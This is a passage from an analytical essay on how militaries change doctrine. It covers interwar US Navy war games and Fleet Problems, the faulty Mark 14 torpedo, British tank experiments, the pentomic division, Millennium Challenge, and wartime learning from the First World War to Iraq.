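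Gallo objects that Jensen explains how officers develop a doctrine but not why they begin. Jensen thinks officers are responding to new operational problems, but Gallo replies that the real cause is whatever created those problems. Jensen concedes that he cannot rule out threats to the Army's core mission as a motive. He also finds little civilian intervention, which is hard to reconcile with his account of networks that include civilian officials.

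### Seven doctrines in two services

Gallo examined five Army doctrines and two Marine Corps ones from 1945 to 2001, asking what prompted each and whether civilians had intervened. His study comes closer than most to a fair test of civilian intervention, because it covers two services over that span and includes changes that turned out to be superficial. He concluded that civilian intervention was neither necessary nor sufficient. It played little part in most of the changes, and Kennedy's intervention failed.

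Gallo also revised Posen's explanation of why threats matter. The United States and the Soviet Union remained the two dominant powers while the Army adopted its three major Cold War doctrines, so a shift in the overall balance of power cannot explain the changes in doctrine. He attributed them to more specific threats, such as an opponent's new weapons or intentions.

The Marine cases are especially useful because few researchers have studied them. In July 1946, Lieutenant General Roy Geiger watched the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll and warned his commandant that a few such bombs could destroy a landing force like those used in the Second World War. The Marines responded with "vertical envelopment," a plan to fly troops ashore by helicopter from widely dispersed ships. They wrote the doctrine before a suitable helicopter existed. In an early 1948 trial, five helicopters needed dozens of flights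 to land 66 men.

Marine leaders also had a more immediate worry. From 1946 to 1952, politicians and the services fought over how to reorganise the armed forces, and some proposals threatened the Corps's future. A new way of landing would help show that the country still needed Marines. Doubts about that need returned after Vietnam, because lightly equipped Marines looked weak against Soviet armour. In 1989 the Corps adopted maneuver warfare, which uses speed and surprise to unbalance a stronger enemy. Civilian reformers such as William Lind supplied many of the ideas, but they had no authority over the Marines.

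Gallo found that services often change before civilians can force them to, in order to keep control of the result. When civilians wanted more attention to irregular war, which Army leaders disliked, the Army made mostly cosmetic changes. It said its "Full-Spectrum Operations" covered every kind of conflict but changed little in its approach to small wars. The Marines changed far more when they feared for their survival. The possibility of civilian intervention may therefore produce real change only when a service's existence is at stake or its officers already see merit in the idea, although two services are weak evidence for a general rule.

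If the Marines developed vertical envelopment partly to keep their support in Congress, outside pressure contributed to it even though no politician had asked for helicopters. So although Gallo's evidence is strong against the claim that civilians must order a change, it is much weaker against the claim that civilians influence change. It also gives Rosen little support, because Gallo found that senior Marines directed both Marine changes and saw no sign that either depended on promoting younger officers who practised the new method.

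### Ideas from junior officers and from allies

Grissom complained that all four schools look at change from the top down. A researcher's choice of evidence can create the same bias. Gallo gives official manuals and the letters of senior officers more weight than articles by junior ones. This makes sense for establishing what a service officially believed, but it is a poor way to find out who thought of it first. Keith Bickel used articles, field orders and personal letters in *Mars Learning* (2001), his history of the Marines' doctrine for small wars between 1915 and 1940. He found that officers who had fought in the Caribbean and Central America had been passing lessons to one another for years before the Corps put them in an official manual.

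Researchers have since written a good deal about change from below, but most of the studies in Griffin's survey are about armies at war in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to an article in Small Wars Journal, researchers have also concentrated almost entirely on combat systems, tactics and procurement. Scholars still know little about how far junior officers can change a military in peacetime.

NATO's leaders have tried to use their authority to bring in ideas from below. For *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2024), Herzog and Kunertova interviewed senior alliance officials about how NATO was responding to technologies such as artificial intelligence and quantum computing. They concluded that NATO "needs a push from above to change." In 2021 its leaders announced DIANA, a programme that offers start-up companies grants, advice and access to military users. Twenty-three member countries also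 agreed to set up a €1 billion fund to invest in such companies over fifteen years. But DIANA's budget was only €50 million, while DARPA, the US agency officials compare it to, had more than $4 billion a year. NATO also cannot make its members adopt what these companies produce, so the new programmes are not yet evidence of a change in how its forces fight.

Allies can also press a military to change, and they may push it in the wrong direction. In *Imitating US Doctrine Cost Europe Its Heavy Combat Power*, Nemeth (2026) describes how American defence secretaries urged European forces to become lighter and easier to send abroad, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Many European leaders complied, partly to keep the United States engaged in Europe. By 2022 Britain, Canada and Germany had 593 tanks between them. Nemeth calculates that they would have had about 1,340 had they kept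 their 2001 ratio of tanks to soldiers. That is close to the 1,400 that researchers at two European think tanks consider the minimum for preventing a rapid Russian breakthrough in the Baltic states.

This calculation probably overstates the effect of doctrine. Nemeth's own figures imply that tanks per soldier had already fallen by more than a quarter in Germany and more than a third in Britain between 1990 and 2001, so the number might well have kept falling anyway. The three countries also sent troops to Afghanistan, so this is only partly a peacetime case. But American officials did get their allies to change, and the new forces were better suited to the wars of the 2000s than to the later danger from Russia.

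### How the explanations fit with Posen and Rosen

Most of these explanations trace change to outside pressure, officers' initiative or some mixture of the two, rather than to a crisis.

| Explanation | Source of change | Fit with Posen | Fit with Rosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's new doctrine (Zisk) | Officers' initiative | Agrees that threats matter; contradicts the need for civilians | Agrees that officers can lead; contradicts his doubts about intelligence |
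| Structure of oversight (Avant) | Outside pressure | Combines: intervention works if civilians agree | Combines: explains why officers could ignore Kennedy |
| Conscription and officers' beliefs (Kier) | Outside pressure, for domestic reasons | Contradicts his account of France | Combines: beliefs limit which theories of victory officers consider |
| Rivalry between services (Sapolsky, Cote) | Outside pressure and officers' initiative | Combines: rivals give civilians expert alternatives | Combines: rivalry strengthens a senior sponsor |
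| Incubators and networks (Jensen) | Officers' initiative | Contradicts the need for intervention | Combines, but change can be faster |
| Specific threats (Gallo) | Officers' initiative, sometimes to forestall civilians | Agrees that threats matter; contradicts the need for orders | Contradicts the need for a promotion pathway |
| Pressure from an ally (Nemeth) | Outside pressure, after the ally's crisis | Combines, but the change may suit the wrong threat | Little bearing |

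Posen's view of threats and Rosen's view of careers can both be right. Isaacson and colleagues use both in their forecasting framework, which includes foreign threats, senior officers who champion a new approach, and career paths that are open to reformers.

Only the allied case in the table begins with a crisis, the attacks of 2001, and those were on the United States rather than on the armies Nemeth studied. But none of the changes came from foresight alone. Soviet officers could follow NATO's debates, the US Navy was competing with the Air Force, and DePuy could study the 1973 war in the Middle East. The Marines of 1946 came closest to preparing for a kind of battle nobody had fought, but even they had seen the effects of the atomic bomb.

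## Can a military find out before a war whether a new way of fighting works?

In peacetime, a military can find out a good deal about what its own people and machines can do, but much less about whether they would beat an enemy. Its leaders may easily mistake a successful exercise for proof that the force would win. In 1948 the Marines could time their helicopter landings, but they could not learn how many helicopters an enemy would have shot down.

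Murray cites the historian Michael Howard, who compared peacetime officers to a surgeon preparing to operate by reading books and practising on rubber dummies for twenty or thirty years. Armed forces can practise in several ways. In a war game, officers command imaginary forces under rules that determine who hits whom. In a full-scale exercise, real ships or troops move against each other, and umpires decide what the shooting would have done. An experimental unit tries out new equipment and methods for months or years. The US Army recently used serving units in this way under its Transformation in Contact programme, which Small Wars Journal's *The Innovation Imperative* (2025) describes as an attempt to drive innovation from below. Officers can also study other countries' wars, which provide evidence from real combat, but not from combat involving their own army.

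War games and exercises leave out different things. A game can cover a whole campaign in a week, but its rules determine every result. Exercises expose crews to bad weather, breakdowns and fatigue, but not to an enemy trying to kill them. A force therefore learns most when it can check one method against another, as the US Navy did between the world wars.

### The game floor at Newport

Students at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played more than 300 games between the world wars. When William Sims returned from the First World War to run the college, he adapted its games to give officers practice in making decisions, since few of them had fought a battle. Students played entire campaigns on charts and single battles with small model ships on a floor marked in squares. In the games, Blue was the United States, Orange was Japan and Red was Britain.

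Screens usually kept the players from seeing the whole floor, so they knew only what their scouts would have reported. Each side wrote orders for the next few minutes of the battle. The umpires moved the models, measured the ranges, worked out the damage and told the players only the results they would have been able to see. Then the players wrote their next orders.

The rules gave each ship a "life" measured in hits from 14-inch shells. Umpires used tables to look up how many hits a given gun would score at a given range. A ship lost speed and firepower as it took hits, so early damage reduced the damage it could do later. According to Murray, Captain Harris Laning, who ran the tactics department, let players use their aircraft more or less as they liked, as long as they stayed within what experienced aviators said the machines could do. When some of the cleverest students told him they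 believed there were better tactics and intended to find them, he backed them.

At the end of 1923, when the US Navy did not yet have an operational carrier, players fought a war game in which Blue had five carriers and Red had four. Blue sent 200 aircraft against the Red fleet and damaged its carriers and one of its battleships. The players concluded that a fleet needed a plan for air defence and that its aircraft should attack the enemy's carriers first.

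The games also suggested why the number of aircraft in one strike mattered so much. Two lines of battleships fire at each other continuously, and each can shift its fire as enemy ships sink. In the standard simple model, every ship sinks enemies at the same steady rate, and a line's fighting strength grows with the square of the number of ships in it. Ten ships would beat eight with about six left, because 10² − 8² = 6².

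Carriers attack in what Murray calls pulses: their aircraft strike together, then have to return, refuel and rearm before they can strike again. Doubling the number of aircraft each carrier can launch at once can therefore prevent the enemy from striking back. Suppose that each side has four carriers and that it takes 40 attacking aircraft to disable one. If every carrier can launch 40 aircraft, the side that finds the enemy first disables all four enemy carriers and faces no counterattack. If every carrier can launch only 20, the first strike disables two, and the two survivors can still send 40 aircraft back.

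The conclusion that it was better to launch more aircraft at once was unusually safe for one drawn from a war game, because it hardly depended on the numbers in the rules. In 1923 nobody knew what share of bombs would hit a warship that was turning hard and shooting back, but the conclusion held whether that share was high or low. A forecast of how many carriers would survive a battle, by contrast, would mostly have repeated the assumptions in the umpires' tables.

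### Checking the games at sea

When Joseph Reeves left the college for the *Langley* in 1925, he could test part of the argument on a real ship. By Murray's figures, within a year he more than tripled the number of aircraft the ship could operate, a faster rise than van Tol describes. Reeves could count and time the launches instead of relying on an umpire's guesses.

The Navy tested larger ideas in its Fleet Problems, mock battles that ended each year's training. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) covers each one, including the questions it raised and the conclusions the Navy drew. There were 21 major ones between 1923 and 1940, and The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) notes that the Navy planned another but cancelled it because of the war. The early ones relied partly on stand-ins. In Fleet Problem I, held off Panama in 1923, battleships represented carriers and a single seaplane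 represented a whole air group. The seaplane dropped miniature bombs on the spillway of the Gatun Dam, which the umpires ruled destroyed.

By Fleet Problem IX, in January 1929, the Navy had the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. *Saratoga* left the attacking fleet, swept wide to the south with one cruiser and launched about 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal before dawn. The raid completely surprised the defenders. The umpires gave the attackers the canal locks, but ruled that the defenders had sunk *Saratoga* three times that day. The raid showed that a carrier could operate far from the battleships, and the rulings suggested that it would be in great danger if it did. Afterwards, with all the senior officers present, the attacking commander said that the fleet would come to accept Reeves's plan for a fast force built around a carrier.

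Umpires often came from the faculty at Newport and went back there afterwards, so what they saw at sea could alter the next year's games. The fleet could then test what the games suggested. Murray thinks this exchange was crucial to carrier aviation, and he also admires the college for testing ideas until they failed instead of trying to confirm them. Repetition probably mattered as much as honesty, because a service that holds a mock war every year can more easily accept a favourite idea failing in one of them.

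Even so, the crews in the Fleet Problems were better than those the Navy could expect in a long war. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Nofi's history points out that slow promotion and low turnover kept the same people together, and that they trained to a very high standard. The Navy also did not act on everything it learned. Games suggested as early as 1921 that a fleet crossing the Pacific would have to take on supplies at sea, but for most of the period the Navy had no money to work out how. Carrier aircraft made a successful mock attack on Pearl Harbor in the early 1930s, but the Navy was still surprised there in 1941.

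The war games at Newport missed more than Chester Nimitz later claimed. Nimitz, who commanded in the Pacific during the war, said they had anticipated everything that happened there except Japan's suicide attacks. In August 1942, off Savo Island, Japanese ships sank four Allied heavy cruisers in a night action that lasted less than an hour. American officers had not known before the war that Japan had a torpedo with several times the range they expected, so their games could have included it only by luck. Murray adds that many of them underrated the Japanese, partly because of racial stereotypes. The officer playing Orange in a game was also American, so he was likely to share his opponents' mistakes about Japan.

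### Learning from events that have not happened

In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, the organization theorists March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) gave a general account of how organizations learn from events too rare to produce a pattern, such as battles and airline crashes. They discussed two broad strategies: learning more from the few events that occurred and simulating events that did not.

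An organization can learn more from one event by treating it as many smaller ones, asking people who saw it differently what happened, and considering how it might have gone otherwise. The Marine Corps Schools at Quantico studied Gallipoli this way, asking what the attackers could have done differently. Between the mid-1920s and the 1930s, Quantico raised the share of its curriculum on landings from 25 to 60 per cent. The Marines and the Navy then tested smoke screens, night landings and different kinds of naval gunfire in a series of exercises.

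Simulated experience includes near misses as well as war games. Aircraft nearly collide much more often than they collide, so an airline that records near misses has far more to study. But a near miss can be taken as evidence either that a crash almost happened or, on the opposite reading, that the precautions work.

The expected number of collisions is the number of near misses multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a collision. If pilots report 200 near misses a year and that chance is one in a thousand, there should be a collision about every five years. If it is one in a hundred, there should be two every year. Better reporting makes the count of near misses more accurate, but somebody still has to estimate the chance. Similarly, in the Navy's carrier experiments, Reeves could measure how many aircraft a carrier launched, but the share that would hit a defended ship came from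 a rulebook.

March and colleagues also distinguished between agreeing on an interpretation and getting it right. An organization needs agreement to act, but its members can agree on something wrong. The Army Air Corps reached such an agreement about unescorted bombing. Murray notes that its school prepared for a generic opponent with no serious air defences and no ability to adapt, and worked out which factories to bomb by studying the American economy. The United States had more than two years to watch other countries bomb each other before its own bombers went to war in Europe in 1942, but Air Corps leaders decided that those countries' experience did not apply to them. In 1943 the United States lost 60 bombers in each of two raids on Schweinfurt.

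### The torpedo that nobody had properly fired

While students at the War College were fighting war games with model ships, the Naval Torpedo Station, also in Newport, was developing the Mark 14, which became the standard torpedo of American submarines. Its secret exploder was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off beneath the keel, where the damage would be greatest. In 1926 the Navy fired two torpedoes with an early version of the exploder at an obsolete submarine. One failed and the other sank it. The Navy did not test the exploder with a live warhead against a ship again before the war.

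Torpedoes cost about $10,000 each, and the Navy's budgets were small. When the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the torpedo, later asked for a target, the chief of naval operations offered an old destroyer, provided the bureau used no live warhead and paid to raise the ship if it sank by accident. Secrecy also kept most submarine officers from learning how the exploder worked. The Navy ran trials with practice heads, but these were lighter than the real warhead, and the torpedo ran at a different depth with them.

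The Mark 14 torpedo had three serious faults, each of which helped to hide the next. It ran about ten feet deeper than its setting, as Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood showed in June 1942 by having submariners fire some through a fishing net off Australia. Once crews had corrected for depth, they found that the magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. Nimitz ordered it switched off in June 1943. More torpedoes then struck their targets directly, but the backup firing pin often jammed on a square hit. The Navy did not have a reliable torpedo until that autumn, nearly two years after it entered the war.

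Testing the torpedo with a fishing net would have been just as cheap in 1938. But a proper test meant destroying the torpedo and possibly a ship as well, whereas the fleet could test a carrier's deck crew in peacetime at almost no extra cost. The more disturbing reason for the failure was organizational, since the bureau that designed the torpedo also judged it. When submariners complained, the bureau first blamed their aim. Exercises at sea did not expose the problem because umpires assumed that the torpedo worked when they ruled that it had hit.

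### Britain's tanks and the cost of gambling

The British army was early to test armoured forces. In February 1926, its professional head, Field Marshal Sir George Milne, agreed to set up an Experimental Mechanized Force, the first fully mechanized brigade in the world. The force trained in 1927 and 1928, and then the army broke it up. Britain had no permanent tank brigade until the 1930s and no armoured division until 1937, by which time Germany had several.

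Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, a conference draft, argues that Britain built on its tank experiments but read far too much into them. In the more familiar account, which owes much to the military writer Basil Liddell Hart, conservative generals threw away Britain's lead. Kuo follows historians who since the 1980s have found the army much keener on tanks than that. J. F. C. Fuller, Liddell Hart and several officers of the Royal Tank Corps believed that formations made up almost entirely of tanks could win battles with little help from infantry or artillery. The trials provided little evidence for this. The experimental units failed to achieve their objectives in the exercises, and the army had too little money to produce reliable data. Critics warned that tanks broke down easily and that anti-tank guns would stop them if they attacked alone. Advocates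 of the tank formations answered that an improved force would get better results.

These two accounts are more compatible than they seem. The army was slow to build armoured formations, and those it built had too many tanks and too little else. Another exercise, in 1934, made matters worse. General Sir John Burnett-Stuart gave a mechanized force of tanks and motorized infantry a hard task under restrictive conditions, partly because he thought the rest of the army needed encouragement. The force did badly, and many officers took this as evidence against putting tanks and motorized infantry in one formation, the combination that later worked.

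This hurt Britain in the North African desert in 1941 and 1942. According to Kuo, British forces began almost every battle there with more tanks, guns and infantry than the enemy, on the open ground their theorists had hoped for. But their armoured brigades attacked with little support and often lost heavily to German anti-tank guns. British forces recovered in the second half of 1942, when the army went back to using tanks, guns and infantry together.

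Kuo uses the case to support a more general argument, which he published the next year in the article *Dangerous Changes* (Kuo 2022). He argues that innovation is most likely to reduce a force's effectiveness when its commitments have outgrown its resources. A new method takes money and people from an old one. Ideally, a service would keep moving them until any further move would lose as much fighting power as it gained, but in peacetime it can only guess where that point is. A service under mild pressure has time to find out gradually. One with growing duties and a shrinking budget, which Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch," is tempted to bet on a method that is supposed to do everything cheaply, and to fund it by giving up methods that are known to work.

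Britain's interwar army fits this description. It had to police an empire that had grown from a fifth to a quarter of the world's land, and Britain had promised to help guarantee the borders between France, Belgium and Germany. Yet the army's budget fell by a quarter in the three years after 1922. Advocates of the tank claimed that one new tank division would be worth at least four existing divisions in a major war, which a general with too few divisions would understandably have wanted to believe.

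The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Kuo acknowledges that his German comparison is not a direct test, because he makes no prediction about how innovation turns out when the pressure is mild. British units in the desert also suffered from unreliable tanks, hurried expansion and frequent changes of command. The US Navy between the wars is also hard to fit to the argument. It had a treaty limit on its ships and small budgets, and it had to prepare to fight Japan across an ocean, yet it developed carriers well, perhaps because it kept its battleships while doing so. The danger may come less from tight budgets than from giving up the old method before there is good evidence for the new one.

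### The pentomic division

The US Army came under similar pressure after the Korean War. President Eisenhower relied on nuclear weapons to save money, and the Army shrank from about 1.5 million soldiers in 1953 to about 900,000 in 1958. Meanwhile, its planners tried to work out how troops could fight on a nuclear battlefield. Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, therefore includes General Taylor's pentomic division among its cases and compares it with its more conventional successor, ROAD.

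Before adopting Taylor's design, the Army had tried an earlier nuclear-age division in field exercises in 1955 and was dissatisfied with it. In September 1956, the 101st Airborne became the first pentomic division. But planners drew up the infantry version while the 101st was still testing the airborne one, and the Army began converting the rest of its infantry divisions in 1957. By then, the Army could use the trials to correct details, but they were unlikely to stop the conversion.

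Ordinary exercises were enough to reveal the design's main weakness. The design had abolished the infantry battalion, so a colonel directly commanded four or five rifle companies, plus mortars and other support, across a much wider area than before. He needed better radios and more armoured carriers and helicopters than the Army had. No exercise could settle whether the division would have survived nuclear war. Troops manoeuvred near real nuclear explosions at the Nevada test site, but these were single blasts, set off at a time everyone knew and at a distance officials considered safe.

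The Army restored the battalions when it replaced the division. It had wasted several years and a lot of money, but no soldiers died in battle because of the mistake. The case is also a modest success for peacetime learning, because the Army found the fault by using the design, without fighting a war. If a major war had broken out in 1959, the design would probably have become a standard example of a disaster.

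### Magula's eight innovations

Magula compares changes that lasted with changes that the organization adopted and later dropped, and explains the difference by two conditions. The first is concept validation, or rigorous testing before a change spreads through the force, which reduces uncertainty about whether it will work. The second is integrative capacity, the degree to which the organization controls its doctrine, equipment and structure, which have to change together. This control lets it carry out a change that would fail if, for example, it adopted the new doctrine without getting the vehicles.

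His eight cases are German and British armour between the wars, the pentomic division, the Marines' vertical envelopment, the Polaris and Atlas missiles, and the Army's Active Defense and AirLand Battle doctrines. He finds that the presence or absence of the two conditions matched the outcome in all eight. Organizations kept a change if they tested it first and could coordinate it, and were more likely to reject it later if they skipped testing, divided authority or did both.

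The two conditions match the outcome in all eight cases, which would happen once in 256 tries if the conditions were irrelevant and each case were a coin toss. Those odds overstate the strength of the evidence, because a researcher who knows that the Army abandoned the pentomic division also knows whether his theory fits better if its trials are rated rigorous or not, and trials of most things look inadequate once the thing has failed. A stronger test would have somebody rate the trials without knowing the result. Six of the eight cases are also American and come from about thirty years of the Cold War, so they share many of the same institutions.

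Magula studies only changes that a military adopted, so his sample cannot include a test that persuaded a service to reject a bad idea, which may be the most valuable kind. A change can also last without working, as the British tank formations showed in the desert.

His two conditions still help explain other cases. Moffett's bureau could adjust the Navy's aircraft and training as results came in from Newport and the fleet, while the Royal Navy had to share control of its aircraft with the RAF. The Mark 14 shows that the conditions can work against each other. The Bureau of Ordnance had almost complete control over its torpedo, which is partly why nobody could make the bureau run a proper test. Control over a change probably helps most when somebody else has the authority to test it.

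### Tests that leaders can lose

Kendall (2022), in *Playing War*, concludes that peacetime experiments are most valuable for building agreement, and questions whether they are mainly about discovery. He examined the US Army's attempt to build a light motorized division in the 1980s, its experiments with digital equipment in the 1990s, and the joint experiments that led up to Millennium Challenge, a huge exercise in 2002. In war, soldiers come to agree on what works because they have been through the same battles, and a peacetime experiment can partly replace that shared experience. A senior sponsor also needs a network of supporters in the other organizations whose help the change requires.

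This describes well how many experiments work, and it explains why Reeves's demonstrations on the *Langley* mattered more than another memorandum would have. But a service might come to agree on something false in the same way, a danger that March and colleagues would recognise.

Millennium Challenge shows how the two aims can conflict. It cost about $250 million and involved some 13,500 people, partly in the field and partly in computer simulations. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then attacked with missiles and small boats. Helped by flaws in the simulation, he sank 16 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier. The controllers refloated the fleet and limited what he could do next. They had a defensible reason, because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in events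 that needed a surviving fleet. But the organizers later said the exercise had supported their ideas, and Van Riper, who had stepped back from his command partway through, said publicly that they had scripted the result.

An exercise can train people or test an idea, but it is hard to do both at once. Refloating the fleet makes sense if the purpose is training, but if the purpose is to find out whether the new methods work, the sinking was the most important result. The proper response was then to ask whether it could happen in reality and run the exercise again.

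Who sets the conditions also matters. Burnett-Stuart arranged for the tanks to struggle, and the controllers of Millennium Challenge protected the fleet. In both cases, the officers in charge had their own reasons for preferring those results. At Newport, students could beat the faculty's ideas with few consequences for anyone. It also helps to measure performance with instruments instead of relying on opinion. Murray says that before the late twentieth century, commanders could not measure how realistically a unit was preparing for combat. After Vietnam, the American services built training ranges that recorded what each aircraft or vehicle did, which made it harder for commanders to explain away their mistakes.

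Timing may be the simplest sign of whether leaders want to learn. The Navy was running carrier war games years before it had to decide how to use its large carriers, while the Army was planning to convert its infantry before the 101st had finished its trials. It helps to ask anyone proposing a test what result would make them drop the idea. If they cannot name one, or have already ordered the equipment, they will probably conclude from the test that they were right.

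## Does war teach militaries better than peace does?

Rosen thought that innovation during a war usually comes late and matters less than innovation before it, even though militaries face a real enemy only in combat. His main reason was that officers can't make much use of the evidence until they have worked out what to measure.

War helps a force do a familiar job better. If gunners keep missing, they can see it and correct their aim. But when officers try a new way of fighting, the usual indicators may not show whether it is helping to win. They need what Rosen called a strategic measure of effectiveness, which links the aim of the war to the operations meant to achieve it, and those operations to something they can count. Battlefield victories alone may not show progress toward that aim. When Colonel Harry Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel in 1975 that the Americans had never lost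 to his army on the battlefield, the colonel replied that this was true but also irrelevant.

### The tank and the cost of an advance

The British army first used tanks on the Somme on 15 September 1916. It had fewer than fifty, and many broke down before they reached the German lines. The rest helped the infantry take the village of Flers, but they did not achieve the breakthrough that many generals still hoped for.

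In Rosen's account, British commanders only gradually came to see the war as one of attrition, in which the side that ran out of men first would lose. They then needed to know how many of their own soldiers they lost for each German casualty they inflicted, but this was hard to work out because their estimates of German casualties were poor.

The Battle of Cambrai, in November 1917, gave the British a clearer way to judge the tank. More than 400 tanks attacked together without the usual long bombardment, and the British advanced up to five miles on the first day with about 4,000 casualties. A similar advance at Third Ypres, which had just ended, had taken over three months and about 250,000 British casualties. The Germans soon recaptured most of the ground at Cambrai, so the battle gained very little territory, but the tank looked extremely valuable because the first day's advance had required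 so many fewer casualties.

The British army had no central system for learning how to use the tank, so J. F. C. Fuller, then a staff officer in the Tank Corps, had to press for one. At Amiens, in August 1918, the army combined hundreds of tanks with infantry, artillery and aircraft. The battle of Cambrai came fourteen months after tanks were first used, and Amiens came almost twenty-three months after, three months before the war ended.

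Confusion about what to measure explains only part of this delay. Within days of the tanks' first battle, Sir Douglas Haig, the British commander in France, asked for a thousand more, so he evidently saw some value in them. Factories then had to build them, and engineers had to make them more reliable.

### American submarines against Japanese shipping

The US Navy had trained its submarine crews to scout for the battle fleet and ambush warships. Hoffman (2016), in *The American Wolf Packs*, blames peacetime exercises for making the crews too cautious. Aircraft easily found submarines in these exercises, and the admiral in charge of the Asiatic squadron threatened to remove any captain whose periscope was sighted. Crews therefore practised attacking from deep water by sound alone. They did not practise night attacks, which the Navy considered unsafe.

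Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy ordered its submarines to sink Japanese merchant ships. By the end of 1942, 350 Pacific Fleet patrols had sunk 180 ships. German submarines in the North Atlantic were sinking the same tonnage in two months.

Submariners could see almost immediately that something was wrong, but the cause was much harder to identify. In December 1941 the *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, as Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* recounts. The captain's aim, his tactics or the Mark 14 torpedo could have been to blame. When captains began to suspect the magnetic exploder, nearly all of them asked permission to disable it, and their superiors refused. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*, some captains disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had fired so many torpedoes. This made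 the Navy's combat reports less accurate.

Rosen attributes the change in tactics mainly to new captains. A submarine captain on patrol makes most decisions alone, so the Navy could change tactics faster by replacing captains than by issuing instructions. Junge, in *The First Skipper Problem*, checked the patrol records and found that the Navy removed 29 of 131 captains in 1942, a smaller share than the roughly one-third removed for timidity in popular accounts of the first year. He counts only 14 removals for poor patrols in 1941 and 1942, and five of those captains later commanded submarines again. He doubts that the removals improved results much, since 76 of almost 200 patrols in the first year made no attack.

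Junge's figures are good evidence against the claim that the navy purged cowards, but weaker evidence against Rosen's argument, because younger officers could also get command through ordinary rotation or in newly built boats. Removing captains was also a rather crude method. Dudley Morton lost command of the *Dolphin* in 1942 because his superior found the boat filthy, but within a year he had become one of the most successful captains of the war in another boat.

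Group attacks also took time to adopt. On 1 April 1943 Admiral Ernest King, by then chief of naval operations, called for submarines to work in groups, and the first group began its patrol exactly six months later. Charles Lockwood, who commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines, was reluctant at first. His captains then worked out their tactics in small war games on the tiled floor of a converted hotel. King had wanted the groups to attack warships, but Lockwood sent them against merchant shipping.

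According to Hoffman's *Wartime Innovation and Learning* (2021), the submarines sank more than 600 ships in 1944 and helped to halve Japan's merchant fleet. The campaign therefore became effective about two years after the first failures. Yet Rosen found that the Navy was very late to understand how these losses were affecting the Japanese economy. It was counting ships and tonnage, which don't distinguish a tanker from a freighter of the same size, even if the enemy is desperate for oil.

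### Escorts for the bombers

American airmen had plenty of warning that bombers needed fighter escorts. In December 1939 the RAF lost about half the bombers in a daylight raid on the German coast, and it soon did most of its bombing at night. The Americans began daylight raids on Germany in January 1943. That spring they tried escorting their bombers with other bombers that carried extra guns, but these were too heavy to keep up once the rest had dropped their bombs.

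In June 1943 General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, demanded a fighter that could accompany the bombers all the way. The solution was mainly to give existing fighters more fuel, some of it in external tanks that the pilot could drop. Long-range Mustangs began escorting bombers in December 1943 and were doing so in large numbers by February and March 1944. Large-scale escort therefore began about eight months after Arnold's demand, a little over a year after the first American raid on Germany and more than four years after the RAF's losses.

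Rosen concludes that Arnold "got lucky." If German fighters had attacked the escorts early in their flight, the Americans would have had to drop their external fuel tanks, losing the fuel they needed to go further. German commanders concentrated their fighters deeper inside Germany, so the escorts could usually burn that fuel first. The Air Forces also had trouble judging what the bombing achieved. Their analysts had overestimated the damage that raids on ball-bearing factories would do and were slow to recognize the importance of oil.

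This difficulty persisted long after the Second World War. The National Interest's *What It Takes to Win* summarizes a study of submarine warfare and air defence from the First World War to the present, which found that militaries often concentrated on destroying enemy forces when other approaches would have suited their aims better. A convoy's escorts, for example, can do their job by keeping a submarine away, even if they never sink it. The focus on destruction may have prolonged some wars.

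In all three of Rosen's wartime cases, effective change took roughly one to two years from the force's own first experience. His successful peacetime innovations took two decades or more, so the wartime changes were much faster. But two years is a large part of most wars, and people die while their commanders work out the answer. The faster changes also relied on earlier work. The Navy already had long-range submarines in 1941, and the Mustang had first flown in 1940.

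### What units learned in Iraq and Afghanistan

The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lasted much longer, but the extra time did not ensure that armies kept what their soldiers learned. Nina Kollars studied the "gun trucks" that American soldiers built in Vietnam and again in Iraq. Crews facing ambushes fixed steel plates and machine guns to cargo trucks and shared their designs. In Griffin's summary, these informal networks dealt well with the immediate problem but did not necessarily produce permanent change. The Army had disposed of nearly all its gun trucks after Vietnam, so soldiers in Iraq had to improvise them again.

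Chad Serena made a related point about the US Army in Iraq. Sergio Catignani, who studied the British army in Afghanistan, went further and argued that good improvisation at the front can make an army less likely to learn. If a platoon commander works around a bad procedure, his superiors have less reason to correct it, and his successor may have to rediscover the workaround. Anthony King and others doubt that the British changed their approach as much as early studies claimed.

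David Barno, a retired American general, and Nora Bensahel found a similar gap between the front and headquarters in *Adaptation Under Fire* (2020). According to a review in Diplomatic Courier, they contrast Colonel Sean MacFarland, who adjusted to the insurgency in his part of Iraq, with General George Casey, who commanded the whole theatre and did not adjust. The Army and Marines published a new counterinsurgency manual in December 2006, almost four years after the invasion, and its writers had worked largely outside the chain of command. The reviewer also blames politicians, who had not wanted to admit that there was an insurgency. Soldiers could report attacks every day, but their reports did little to change the strategy while their leaders refused to accept that an insurgency was the cause.

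### What the US Army chose to remember about Vietnam

The US Army had fought guerrillas for years in Vietnam, so it should have had less to learn in Iraq. Raveh (2016) notes in *Why Do Militaries Struggle to Learn?* that even during the Vietnam War, units had to relearn lessons other units had already learned. The Army probably made this worse by sending most soldiers for only a year.

Cassidy's *Prophets or Praetorians?* compares two postwar explanations for the Army's failure in Vietnam. A 1980 BDM Corporation study for the Army War College criticized the Army for fighting too conventionally and neglecting politics, and concluded that it still did not know how to fight this kind of war. Summers, who had taken part in the exchange about battlefield victories, then wrote a book for the same college arguing almost the opposite, that the Army had not fought conventionally enough. The Army largely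 shelved the BDM study and put Summers's book on its reading lists.

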